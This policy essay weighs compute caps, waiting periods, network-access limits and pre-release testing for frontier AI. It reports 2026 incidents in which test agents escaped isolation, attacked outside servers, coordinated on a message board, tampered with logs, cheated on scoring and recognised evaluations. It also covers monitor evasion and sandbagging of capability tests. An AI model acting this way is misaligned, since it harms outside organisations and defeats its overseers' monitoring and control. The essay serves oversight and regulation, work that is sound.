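The most obvious way for companies to evade limits on using AI for research is to disguise the research as service to customers. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data or records left over from serving customers. Companies would then lose one way to learn where their models fail. To check compliance, the group would prefer to have auditors inside the companies, but it thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties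 were harsh.

A company could also get around its cap by moving research to another firm. It might rent chips to a friendly start-up, let the start-up run the experiments, and then buy either the results or the start-up itself. The regulator would have to count affiliates' research towards the company's cap and treat buying recent research much like buying training data.

The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure how capable the companies' models are and tighten the shares if progress is too fast. A company could game this by training its models to do badly on tests of AI research. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on the same tasks to see whether the ability comes back, and by having AI systems review the company's research records for signs that it trained the models to do badly.

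All of these answers have gaps, but a compute cap gives a company less to dispute than an assessment of risk would. In August, the AI Futures Project considered limits on assessed risk ideal if the government could run them well. By December, Lifland explicitly favored research compute caps over Amodei's approach, which is to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He linked to a post from the group arguing that pacing based on safety cases is the wrong approach "right now".

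### How a waiting period works

A waiting period limits which models can take part in AI research, but not how much computing power the research can use. Amodei includes a waiting period in his five principles for frontier AI legislation. He would set it at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could increase it substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day waiting period, which it may lengthen. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested allowing only AI models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research.

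| Proposal | Length | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary trial | 14 days | Each new model that advances the frontier |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities |
| AI Futures Project | Perhaps 9 months | Every model used for AI research |

During the wait, the company can keep using its older models for research, which makes the rule much less disruptive than a ban. An engineer who wants a model to write data-filtering code can use an older one, and nobody has to decide whether data-filtering code is dangerous.

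The company can also sell the new model while its own researchers wait. The AI Futures Project likes this because the public would get models before they were used for research inside the company, the reverse of what usually happens now. Society could react to each model before it had helped to build a stronger one. But researchers at other AI companies could also use the model once it was on sale. The nine-month rule would forbid them from using it for capability research, but Anthropic's trial binds only Anthropic, so a competitor could in principle use a new Claude model for that purpose on the day it came out.

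A regulator could instead set a rule that doesn't depend on dates, such as allowing only models below a certain capability score to assist AI research, or banning AI assistance entirely. The AI Futures Project thinks a fixed capability ceiling would be feasible for one country acting alone only if the ceiling were fairly high.

Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from its 14-day wait, with good reason: safety researchers get the strongest model first and have two weeks to look for problems before it is used to build its successor. But Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety. A compute cap also requires separating safety work from capability work, and that boundary may be even harder to police here. If the new model writes better software for a safety team's experiments, the capability team can use that software an hour later.

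The same critic, who uses coding agents daily, says one of his agents twice ignored a written rule and sent changes to a shared code repository. He concludes that a written rule is only a request, and that reliable restrictions have to be built into the software. A company could apply this by blocking the new model from the accounts and computers its capability teams use, instead of telling staff not to use it.

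The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. It also suggests that the company could do safety research with the new model only inside the published allocation. Anyone claiming the exemption would then have to publish the results, which would at least make the hour-later problem visible.

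### From one wait to the total delay

Lifland reports the AI Futures Project model's predictions for full automation of AI research, when an AI system matches the best human researchers in the field, and for automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
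| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A 14-day wait before using each new model delays a company's research by much less than 14 days, because research continues with the old model. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, then in 14 days with the old model the company does work that would have taken 14 ÷ 1.5 = 9.3 days with the new one. It loses 4.7 days, about a third of the wait. If it goes through three generations before a milestone, it loses 14 days in total, and over six generations it loses 28.

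Although these inputs are invented and other combinations would give the same totals, they reproduce the general pattern. For waits of 60 to 90 days, the same calculation gives a delay of two to three months over three generations and four to six months over six generations, a little more than the model predicts.

The calculation changes if generations of models start to arrive faster. A cycle here runs from the end of one model's training, through the wait, to the end of training for a successor that the model helped to build. The next table shows the most cycles that fit in a year, based on how long the company needs to build the successor once it is allowed to use the model.

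| Waiting period | Successor takes 90 days | Successor takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 37 |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 15 |
| 75 days | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 9 months | 1.0 | 1.3 |

A waiting period works like a speed limit in that it has little effect unless development is fast. If development takes 90 days, a 14-day wait removes about one cycle in seven. If it takes 10 days, the same wait removes more than half of the cycles, and a 75-day wait removes almost nine in ten. These figures don't cover all new models, because the company could still finish others during the wait with help from older models.

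The AI Futures Project finds the same pattern when it compares its nine-month rule with its compute shares. Under the nine-month rule, progress is faster while models are fairly weak and slower once they are strong. Since the group thinks time is most valuable when models are strong, this counts in favour of waiting periods. The rule would also delay when AI systems become capable enough to sabotage AI research or make the next model loyal to themselves.

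Sceptics may also find a waiting period easier to accept. Someone who doubts that AI will ever speed up its own development much should expect a waiting period to impose little burden. One condition Fist and colleagues set for any intervention is that it should impose little burden, or be clearly beneficial, even if the risks of automated research prove unlikely. A waiting period comes close to meeting that condition, but a 5 percent compute cap doesn't, because companies would give up most of their research whether or not the danger was real.

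Lifland acknowledges that his modelled delays rest on generous assumptions. He assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. His figures are medians from wide distributions. He also assumes that the 14-day wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The difference between two weeks and four is small compared with the uncertainty about timing. AI Futures Project members' median dates for the full automation of software engineering range from 2027 to 2030.

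Measured by delay alone, a 14-day wait is nearly negligible. Lifland calls it "non-negligible" and says it is good practice for this kind of restriction, though he would like a longer one. According to The Straits Times's summary, Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

That defence is partly fair, but it means a two-week wait could be very valuable if evaluators use it to search the new model for signs of sabotage, and of little value if nobody looks. A better way to choose the length would be to ask how long those checks take and set the wait a bit longer. If they take six weeks, 14 days is too short regardless of the modelled delay.

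### Many small upgrades

Companies release several models a year, and not all of them are clearly new. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 48 days later, on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. A law that covers models with "significantly greater capabilities" has to specify which of these releases qualify and what they are compared with.

Suppose the waiting period applies only when a model scores more than 5 points above its predecessor on some index of capabilities. A company could make four upgrades of 2 points each, and its researchers would have a model 8 points better without waiting. To prevent this, the regulator should compare each model with the last one that completed a waiting period. The third upgrade, at 6 points, would then have to wait. The company could still use the first two immediately, so a threshold of this kind always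 lets some improvement through. Lifland's figures for the 60-to-90-day rule assume that every improvement has to wait, so the actual delays would be shorter than the modelled ones.

The nine-month rule avoids the comparison because it depends on a date and covers every model. That date has to be when the model last received training of any kind. If it were only the date of pretraining, a company could take a model pretrained ten months ago, improve it with reinforcement learning last week and use it for research today.

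A fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from a model's weights, can help with this. Changing even one weight changes the code. The company would file the fingerprint with an auditor when training ends, and the waiting period would begin only then. Later, the auditor could recalculate the code for whatever model the researchers were using. If it didn't match a filed fingerprint whose waiting period was over, the company would be breaking the rule. The auditor wouldn't need to keep a copy of the weights, so the check would add little to the risk of theft.

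The fingerprint shows that a model has changed but not by how much, so a minor repair to stop a model leaking customers' data would restart the waiting period just as a major improvement would. During the new wait, the researchers could use the unrepaired version, which is a problem if the repair concerned safety. The regulator might allow such repairs at once if an evaluator found no gain in capability, but the rule would then again depend on a judgement about capability.

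A waiting period also doesn't stop a company from running older models heavily or giving them better tools. A research compute cap limits how much the company can run them, but lets it use its newest and least understood model for whatever research remains. The AI Futures Project still recommends choosing either its compute shares or its nine-month rule, not both, though it would allow the nine-month rule to be combined with the minimum for published safety research. Choosing one keeps the system simple, but a regulator who chooses the waiting period would have to monitor how much of a company's growing stock of chips goes to running older models as researchers.

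## Restricting agents' access to networks and production systems

A research compute cap and a waiting period both allow some models to keep working as agents, and neither limits which systems those agents can reach. An older model that a company may lawfully use for research can still break into another company's servers if it has an internet connection. Restricting access addresses that problem directly and can apply to both old and new models.

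### Five levels of access

| Level | What an agent can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Use files and programs on one isolated machine | The isolation has a flaw, or someone sets it up wrongly |
| Approved destinations | Contact a short list of services, such as a library of software packages | One of those services has a flaw that leads to the wider internet |
| Read-only internet | Look up any public web page | Private data leaks out in the agent's requests |
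| Open internet | Send messages, upload files, open accounts | The agent attacks or deceives outsiders |
| Credentials for live systems | Change records and settings that people depend on | The agent deletes data, moves money or cuts off a service |

Read-only web access is harder to enforce than it sounds, because an agent has to send a request to fetch a page, and that request can carry information to whoever runs the site. A company can instead have agents practise on a stored copy of the web. OpenAI has built one for training, in which its agents use browsers and other tools, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

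A single insecure service can make a list of approved destinations unsafe. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI cut the connections available to its models in training and testing but kept some for measurement, logging and checking identities. It later had other agents attack these services, and they found flaws in almost every one that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A regulator should therefore ask a company to justify every destination on its list, including those for routine functions such as logging.

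An agent with no internet access can still do harm if it has credentials. A hospital might give an agent the password to its appointment system but no internet connection, and the agent could still cancel every operation scheduled for Monday. A rule should restrict network access and credentials separately, and should distinguish passwords that let an agent read records from those that let it change them.

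### Different levels for different uses

The same model may be trained, tested, used inside the company and sold to customers within a few months, and the right level of access differs between these uses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model in training may not have finished its safety training. Testers may switch off safeguards to see what the model can do. Customers get a more finished product, but they use it in far more varied ways.

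A regulator might write a rule like this:

| Use | Ordinary level | Level after a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No network, with a stored copy of the web | No tools at all |
| Testing | No network, unless an outside reviewer approves the set-up | No network, and no tests with reduced safeguards |
| Internal work | Approved destinations, with credentials for one task at a time | Approved destinations, and no power to change live systems |
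| Customers | Open internet, with whatever credentials the customer grants | Read-only internet, with human approval for changes to live systems |

OpenAI has some evidence in favour of letting customers connect a model freely to other systems even though it was kept offline in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tendency of the company's models to compromise infrastructure during one hacking test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. But the company made this measurement itself, on one test, after the attack. A 100-fold reduction would also be offset if customers ran 100 times as many risky tasks as the company's testers did.

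### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on difficult hacking exercises, with fewer safeguards than the models its customers use. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. Instead, they set up a shared message board, reached the internet and attacked other companies' systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Separately, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data or its products.

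METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days in total that three investigators spent on OpenAI's premises. One of them was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and spent days trying to make the test's scoring software accept cheating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

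The choice of tasks seems to have mattered a good deal. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Some agents recognised the activity as hacking and refused to join in. Without restricting network access, a regulator could reduce the risk by requiring companies to remove impossible tasks from such tests, or at least to reward agents that report a task as impossible and stop.

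At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. It blamed an outside partner's mistake in configuring the tests. Anthropic says that most such tests have no internet connection and that the model is told this. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, adds that Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and that two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

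The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a much higher rate. It reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during cybersecurity testing, according to Reuters. The institute counted 19 such actions in 10 of its 122 runs, so about 8 percent of runs contained at least one. The two rates come from different tests and can't be used to compare models, but they show how much the measured rate depends on the test.

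On 20 September, another OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline reached an outside chatbot and asked it for help. This agent was looking for information about a person, not practising hacking.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, told ChinaTalk before this that the July attack hadn't surprised him much. He argued that if a company removes a model's safeguards, runs a thousand copies and tells them to hack, some will hack things they shouldn't. That explains the July attack fairly well, but not what happened on 20 September. Amodei is more worried about future attacks, and thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over enough internet-connected computers to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast depends on how fast capabilities grow and how little safeguards improve, and companies have improved some safeguards since.

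A regulator can restrict access without deciding between these two views. If Lambert is right that stripped-down models given hacking tasks will predictably hack, companies have even less excuse for running them near a live network.

### How access came back

OpenAI stopped the training run involved in the September incident and then suspended all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The suspension did not affect ChatGPT or the service that other companies build on, the Chinese report notes. (News coverage differs on the cause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the suspension to agents' probing of US government websites, whereas OpenAI's report gives the events of 20 September as the reason.)

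OpenAI set two conditions for lifting the suspension, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and attack its own system again to look for others. The company judged that it had met both conditions and restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the scoring had correctly penalised that model's behaviour.

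| Restriction | How long it lasted | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: code execution and internet tools in research clusters, from July | Varied between projects | OpenAI judged each project safe under new controls |
| OpenAI: tools, training and testing for its most capable models, September | 11 days from the incident | Gap closed and system attacked again; training stays offline |
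| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | "Several weeks", ending by 31 August | New safeguards in place |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Most training had resumed by 31 August, but not all | Manual review, or a better monitor |

Anthropic's monitor is a classifier, a program that flags suspicious behaviour. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid encouraging the model to evade it. If training penalised a model for each alarm, the model could learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. Anthropic kept some high-risk environments closed until staff could review them by hand, and kept others closed until it had an updated classifier.

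OpenAI restored tools in October but not internet access. It will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it hasn't explained what those safeguards would look like. A regulator would have to specify them, probably by listing the tests an outside team must run and the results that count as a pass.

In each of these cases, the company that imposed the restriction also decided when to end it. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a trial review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards it uses, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

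Finding out why an agent misbehaved also takes longer than closing the gap it used. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months because investigators must trace the behaviour back through training and check whether the company's remedies address the cause. Restoring access in two steps would therefore be sensible. The company could resume offline work once it had closed the gap and an outsider had tested the fix, but regain wider access only after the investigation.

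### What an order could require

The bluntest order would suspend all tool use. The model could still answer questions in text, but it couldn't run programs, browse the web or operate other software. The law would have to define "tool" broadly, as OpenAI did in September. Otherwise, a company could get around the order by having the model write commands for a separate program to carry out.

A milder order moves agents down one level of access, for example from the open internet to approved destinations, so much of the work can continue. OpenAI's offline training shows that restricting access is practical even for agents that will later use the web, although they might learn some skills less well from saved pages than from live ones.

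An order could also require human approval for named actions, such as using a new credential, publishing software or deleting records. The list has to be short. If 1,000 agents each made four requests an hour, and each request took a person 30 seconds to review, the company would need 33 people doing nothing else, and they would soon approve requests without reading them. If each agent made one request a day, one person could review them all in a little over eight hours.

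The approval also has to arrive through a channel that agents can't write to. During the July attack, one agent doubted that it had permission to act against Hugging Face and stopped. Another agent posted a go-ahead on the message board, and the first took that as authorisation and carried on.

Limiting how many agents run together would make it harder for them to combine their work. A group of 1,200 agents has 719,400 possible pairs. Splitting it into 24 groups of 50 leaves 29,400 pairs that can communicate, about 4 percent as many. But this works only if the groups share no services, and OpenAI's agents were each supposed to be separate already. The limit should also cover how long each agent works, because a company could otherwise run fewer agents for longer, and OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning were the main drivers of the attack.

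Any order, however mild, should require reliable logs and a tested means of shutdown. Agents in the July incident tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. The company should therefore record agents' actions on a separate system that the agents can't reach, and an inspector should compare those records with the agents' own accounts.

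OpenAI's September incident shows why automatic shutdowns need testing too. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it within another three. The automatic stop then failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI had adopted a rule in August that staff should pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If that rule covered this alert, staff took five times as long as it allows.

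The July agents posted about 417 messages an hour on average, so they would have exchanged more than 1,000 in two and a half hours. A regulator could set a maximum time from the first prohibited action to a complete stop and hold unannounced drills to check whether the company meets it.

### What should set off a restriction

A restriction could begin when a model reaches a certain level of cyber capability, when it fails a containment test, or when an agent causes a real incident.

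A model's capability gives the earliest warning because developers can act on it before any harm occurs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all tool use by its Astra model as soon as it concluded that the model might be "Critical" for cybersecurity. But a threshold at "Critical" would probably have missed the July attack, which ran mainly on a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model than Astra. OpenAI now requires monitoring of training and tests with tools for every model at Sol's level or above, and a regulator could use a similar threshold for its basic access rules.

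A containment test examines the model together with the barriers around it, which is closer to what the regulator cares about. Testers put the model in its usual environment, give it a hard task and check whether it takes any unsanctioned actions. If such actions occur at a rate of *p* per run, testers need roughly 3 ÷ *p* runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

| True rate | Runs needed |
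|---|---|
| 8.2 percent, as in the UK tests | About 36 |
| 1 percent | About 300 |
| 0.1 percent | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 47,000, as in Anthropic's review | About 141,000 |

Rare failures still matter because companies run so many agents. At a rate of one in 47,000, a million runs would produce about 21 incidents, and that could happen every day if companies ran a million a day. The formula also assumes that runs are independent. In July, agents shared what they found, so testing one agent at a time could have missed the main danger, however often the testers repeated the test.

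A clean test result is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic says its audits before release did not reveal that its models had problems this severe. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, to test whether the model looks for an illegitimate one.

The opposite problem is that thorough enough testing will nearly always find a weakness. OpenAI's attacking agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. If any escape had counted as a failure, OpenAI could never have restarted. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's narrower justification, that its tests had found no way online that agents could "trivially exploit" without the monitors noticing. That is a reasonable basis for a pass mark, but "trivially"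 needs a numerical definition, such as a limit on the computing power the attackers may use.

Companies might also test less if they could lose their tools by failing a test. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that rules that block only dangerous deployments discourage companies from running tests in which a model might do something bad. A regulator could address this problem by making the tests compulsory and having outsiders run them.

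A real incident is the hardest trigger to dispute, but it comes latest and only works if someone notices it. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 46 days before they broke into Hugging Face's servers. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. If unauthorised network access had been the trigger, even without any harm, a regulator could have ordered the agents offline about six weeks before the attack.

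The three triggers suit orders of different severity. A regulator could set the ordinary level of access by the model's capability, which a company knows in advance. If the model fails a containment test, the regulator could lower its access by one level until the company repairs the fault. If it accesses anyone else's system without authorisation, the regulator could suspend all tool use for that model and for others trained in the same way.

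### Speed, and what the restriction leaves out

The great advantage of restricting access is that it can take effect within hours. A company can cut off its agents almost at once if all their traffic goes through one gateway it controls, but if each team has made its own connections, the company has to find them first. The regulator should therefore require gateways and drills long before it needs to order a restriction.

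The order also leaves the model intact, so researchers can keep studying it and the company can restore access if the alarm turns out to be false. OpenAI paused access to an earlier model, built to work alone for very long periods, after it behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. OpenAI then wrote new tests based on that behavior, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring.

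Stopping an agent abruptly can also harm customers. If an agent is stopped halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database, some records could end up in neither place. An order covering live systems should let agents finish or reverse their current step, with a person watching, unless the agent itself is the threat.

Restricting access does little to slow the growth of capabilities. OpenAI's training continued offline after 1 October, and nothing suggests that its models stopped improving. Suspending all tool use does interrupt reinforcement learning that depends on tools, as it did in September, so a company will press to end the suspension quickly. Thieves could still steal an offline model's weights and connect their copy to anything they liked. Westover compares waiting for a dangerous deployment to braking only at the edge of a cliff. The comparison also applies to relying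 on access rules alone, because the restricted models keep getting better at finding ways around them.

The barrier itself can also fail. Anthropic's models were on the internet because of someone's mistake, without anyone having decided to allow it. A machine's actual access may differ from the level set in law, so someone has to test the connections after every change. This includes connections at outside testing firms, which a rule addressed only to developers would miss.

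Openly downloadable models are a much bigger gap. Anyone with enough chips can run one without restrictions, and OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as the models in the July attack. A regulator could still put conditions on the cloud companies that rent out chips, but not on someone running the model on their own machines in another country. For those cases, the time gained by restricting the frontier companies is useful mainly if banks, hospitals and software firms use it to repair their own systems.

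Some defenders need capable agents to make repairs. Anthropic suspended access to its newest models in June, just after opening Mythos to more than 150 organisations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports frustration among the company's security customers. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, argued that finding a weakness is very different from using it in an attack, and that access to Mythos didn't necessarily need restricting yet. The July attack suggests the difference is smaller than he claimed, but his objection to a blanket suspension is still reasonable. A regulator could let approved defenders keep using the model on copies of their own systems, with no outside connection, and only block it from acting on live systems.

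## Holding back release until independent tests are done

OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline, but customers connect the finished models to whatever they like. Unlike the 90-day hold described earlier, requiring independent tests before release can reveal a reason to block a model before customers connect it to anything, though someone must then have the power to block it.

### From notice to appeal

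A release gate begins when the company tells the regulator that a model is coming, what it expects the model to do and when it hopes to release it. Notice before training gives testers months to prepare, but they hardly know what to prepare for. They know more if the company waits until training ends, but may then have no time to recruit specialists such as virologists. A regulator could ask for a short notice early and a full one later.

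The testers then need more access than customers get. If the company offers only the customer product, with every safeguard switched on, testers can learn how well the safeguards work, but not what the model could do for someone who got round them. To find that out, they need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. To look for deception, they also need to read the model's reasoning and perhaps examine its internal workings. Each extra copy or account gives thieves another target, so the testers' computers should be about as secure as the company's.

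Testers could work for the government or for licensed private firms. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, evaluate models before release. Private firms certified by CAISI would carry out periodic assessments. In a commentary of the same title on the blueprint, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) argues that with only about five frontier companies to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The government also holds classified knowledge about weapons, although she warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use it in tests don't exist in usable form. Private firms can pay more for scarce staff, but they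 depend on fees from the companies they test. The regulator could reduce that dependence by choosing the testing firm itself and billing the AI company.

The law can set a fixed test period or make the company wait until the model meets a standard. Companies can plan for a fixed period, but a dangerous model can still be released when it ends. A standard would prevent that release, provided the standard can be defined. Khan notes that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although several parts of it rely on the term.

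Testers can't always give a model a clear pass or fail. Before GPT-5.6 Sol was released, METR measured how long a task the model could complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. Testers can also disagree with each other. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI's own biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed little progress over GPT-6 Astra, but an outside firm, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The law therefore needs a rule for inconclusive results. The company knows most about the model and profits from its release, so it seems reasonable to make the company resolve the doubt.

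Under OpenAI's blueprint, the company decides whether to release a model after testing, but it has to publish the findings and how it responded. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let a government agency block a model or pull it from the market. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei based this approach on aircraft inspection. By November, he wanted the agency to be able to block training and a company's internal use of its models too.

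| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework, with Amodei's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests before release | CAISI | Qualified third parties |
| Can the government block release? | No, it can only recommend changes | Yes, and it can withdraw a model later |
| Use inside the company | Periodic outside assessments | The government can block it |

How effective a regulator's power to block a release is depends on who has the burden of proof. When tests can't determine whether a model is dangerous, it is released if the agency must prove danger, but held if the company must prove safety. Anthropic's leaked draft bill may favor release. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Zvi lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks it would set an enormously high bar for the government to block anything.

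The last step is appeal, and events in June show why it matters. The White House used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after Amazon told it about a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Zvi in *AI #173*, the method was to ask the model to fix a piece of code, which revealed the code's security flaws. He says older models could find the same flaws. The administration said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Zvi thinks that was impossible, because a model that can repair a flaw can also find it. Anthropic had no written test to pass and had to appeal to the same administration that had issued the order.

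The administration still rejected formal licensing. Its departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said in July that under President Trump there would never be an agency requiring "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out", as Zvi reports in *AI #176 Part 2*. But companies also need lawyers for an improvised process, and they can't plan for it. A formal release review would give written reasons and a hearing before a panel with technical members, perhaps within two weeks. The model would stay on hold in the meantime. Testers should also be able to appeal, because a company has no reason to contest a mistaken approval.

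### When time runs out

OpenAI's blueprint lets a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI doesn't finish testing it within the legal time limit, for example because it lacks staff or hardware. Khan concludes that the testing requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows.

Suppose five companies each submit six models a year, and each evaluation takes one team six weeks. Two teams could complete about 17 of the 30 evaluations, so 13 models would reach the public without a finished test. Four teams could handle all 30 if the submissions were evenly spread, but they wouldn't be. Google alone released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

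Release by default also rewards a company for giving testers access slowly or submitting its model in a busy week. The testing period should therefore start only when the testers confirm that they have everything they need. If models are held by default instead, an agency could block one indefinitely by doing nothing. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

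If the tests aren't done by the deadline, the default could depend on how dangerous the model is. If the company and the testers' early results both put the model below a set level of capability, the company could release it. A model above that level would stay on hold for one extension, after which a named official would have to approve or refuse its release in writing.

### Which models, and which results

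A threshold determines which models need testing. Anthropic's framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, if they also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The financial conditions exempt small companies, even if they build dangerous models. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model from the earlier example would not need testing if its developer earned $400 million and spent $800 million on research. Anthropic proposes reviewing the criteria every year and eventually basing them on capability. OpenAI's blueprint covers "the most capable frontier models" without giving a number. Khan says that until someone sets the threshold and decides who pays, nobody can tell whether the rule protects start-ups or keeps them out.

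Another threshold determines which test results stop a release. Companies' capability levels are an obvious starting point. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, and Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

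Both levels determine when safeguards are necessary, but neither prohibits release. People at OpenAI then judge whether the safeguards are good enough. A group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. 80,000 Hours adds that since 2025 the framework has allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

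Anthropic's CB-1 risk level covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones that could do far more damage. CB-1 is easier to test because specialists can compare a model's instructions with methods they know work. There is no proven method to compare against for a weapon that nobody has built, so a finding on CB-2 depends more on expert opinion.

A regulator could use these levels, but it would have to add a pass mark for the safeguards. For example, the safeguards could pass only if a team of ten experts, given 500 hours and the same access as a paying customer, failed to get any Critical-level help from the model.

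### Two Astras released, one withdrawn

OpenAI had warned in August that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

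OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI had encrypted saved copies of the model and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that some cybersecurity customers got access first and that other paying customers were to follow. Users of the free and cheapest plans did not get access.

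OpenAI had encouraging evidence about Astra's behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* reports that in a test based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol exceeded its authority 48 percent of the time and Astra never did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent testing group. According to the AI news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that because Astra so often recognised when it was being tested, its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI released the model anyway, which its blueprint would also have allowed. Under Amodei's proposal, an official would have had to decide how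 to respond to a competent tester's inconclusive result.

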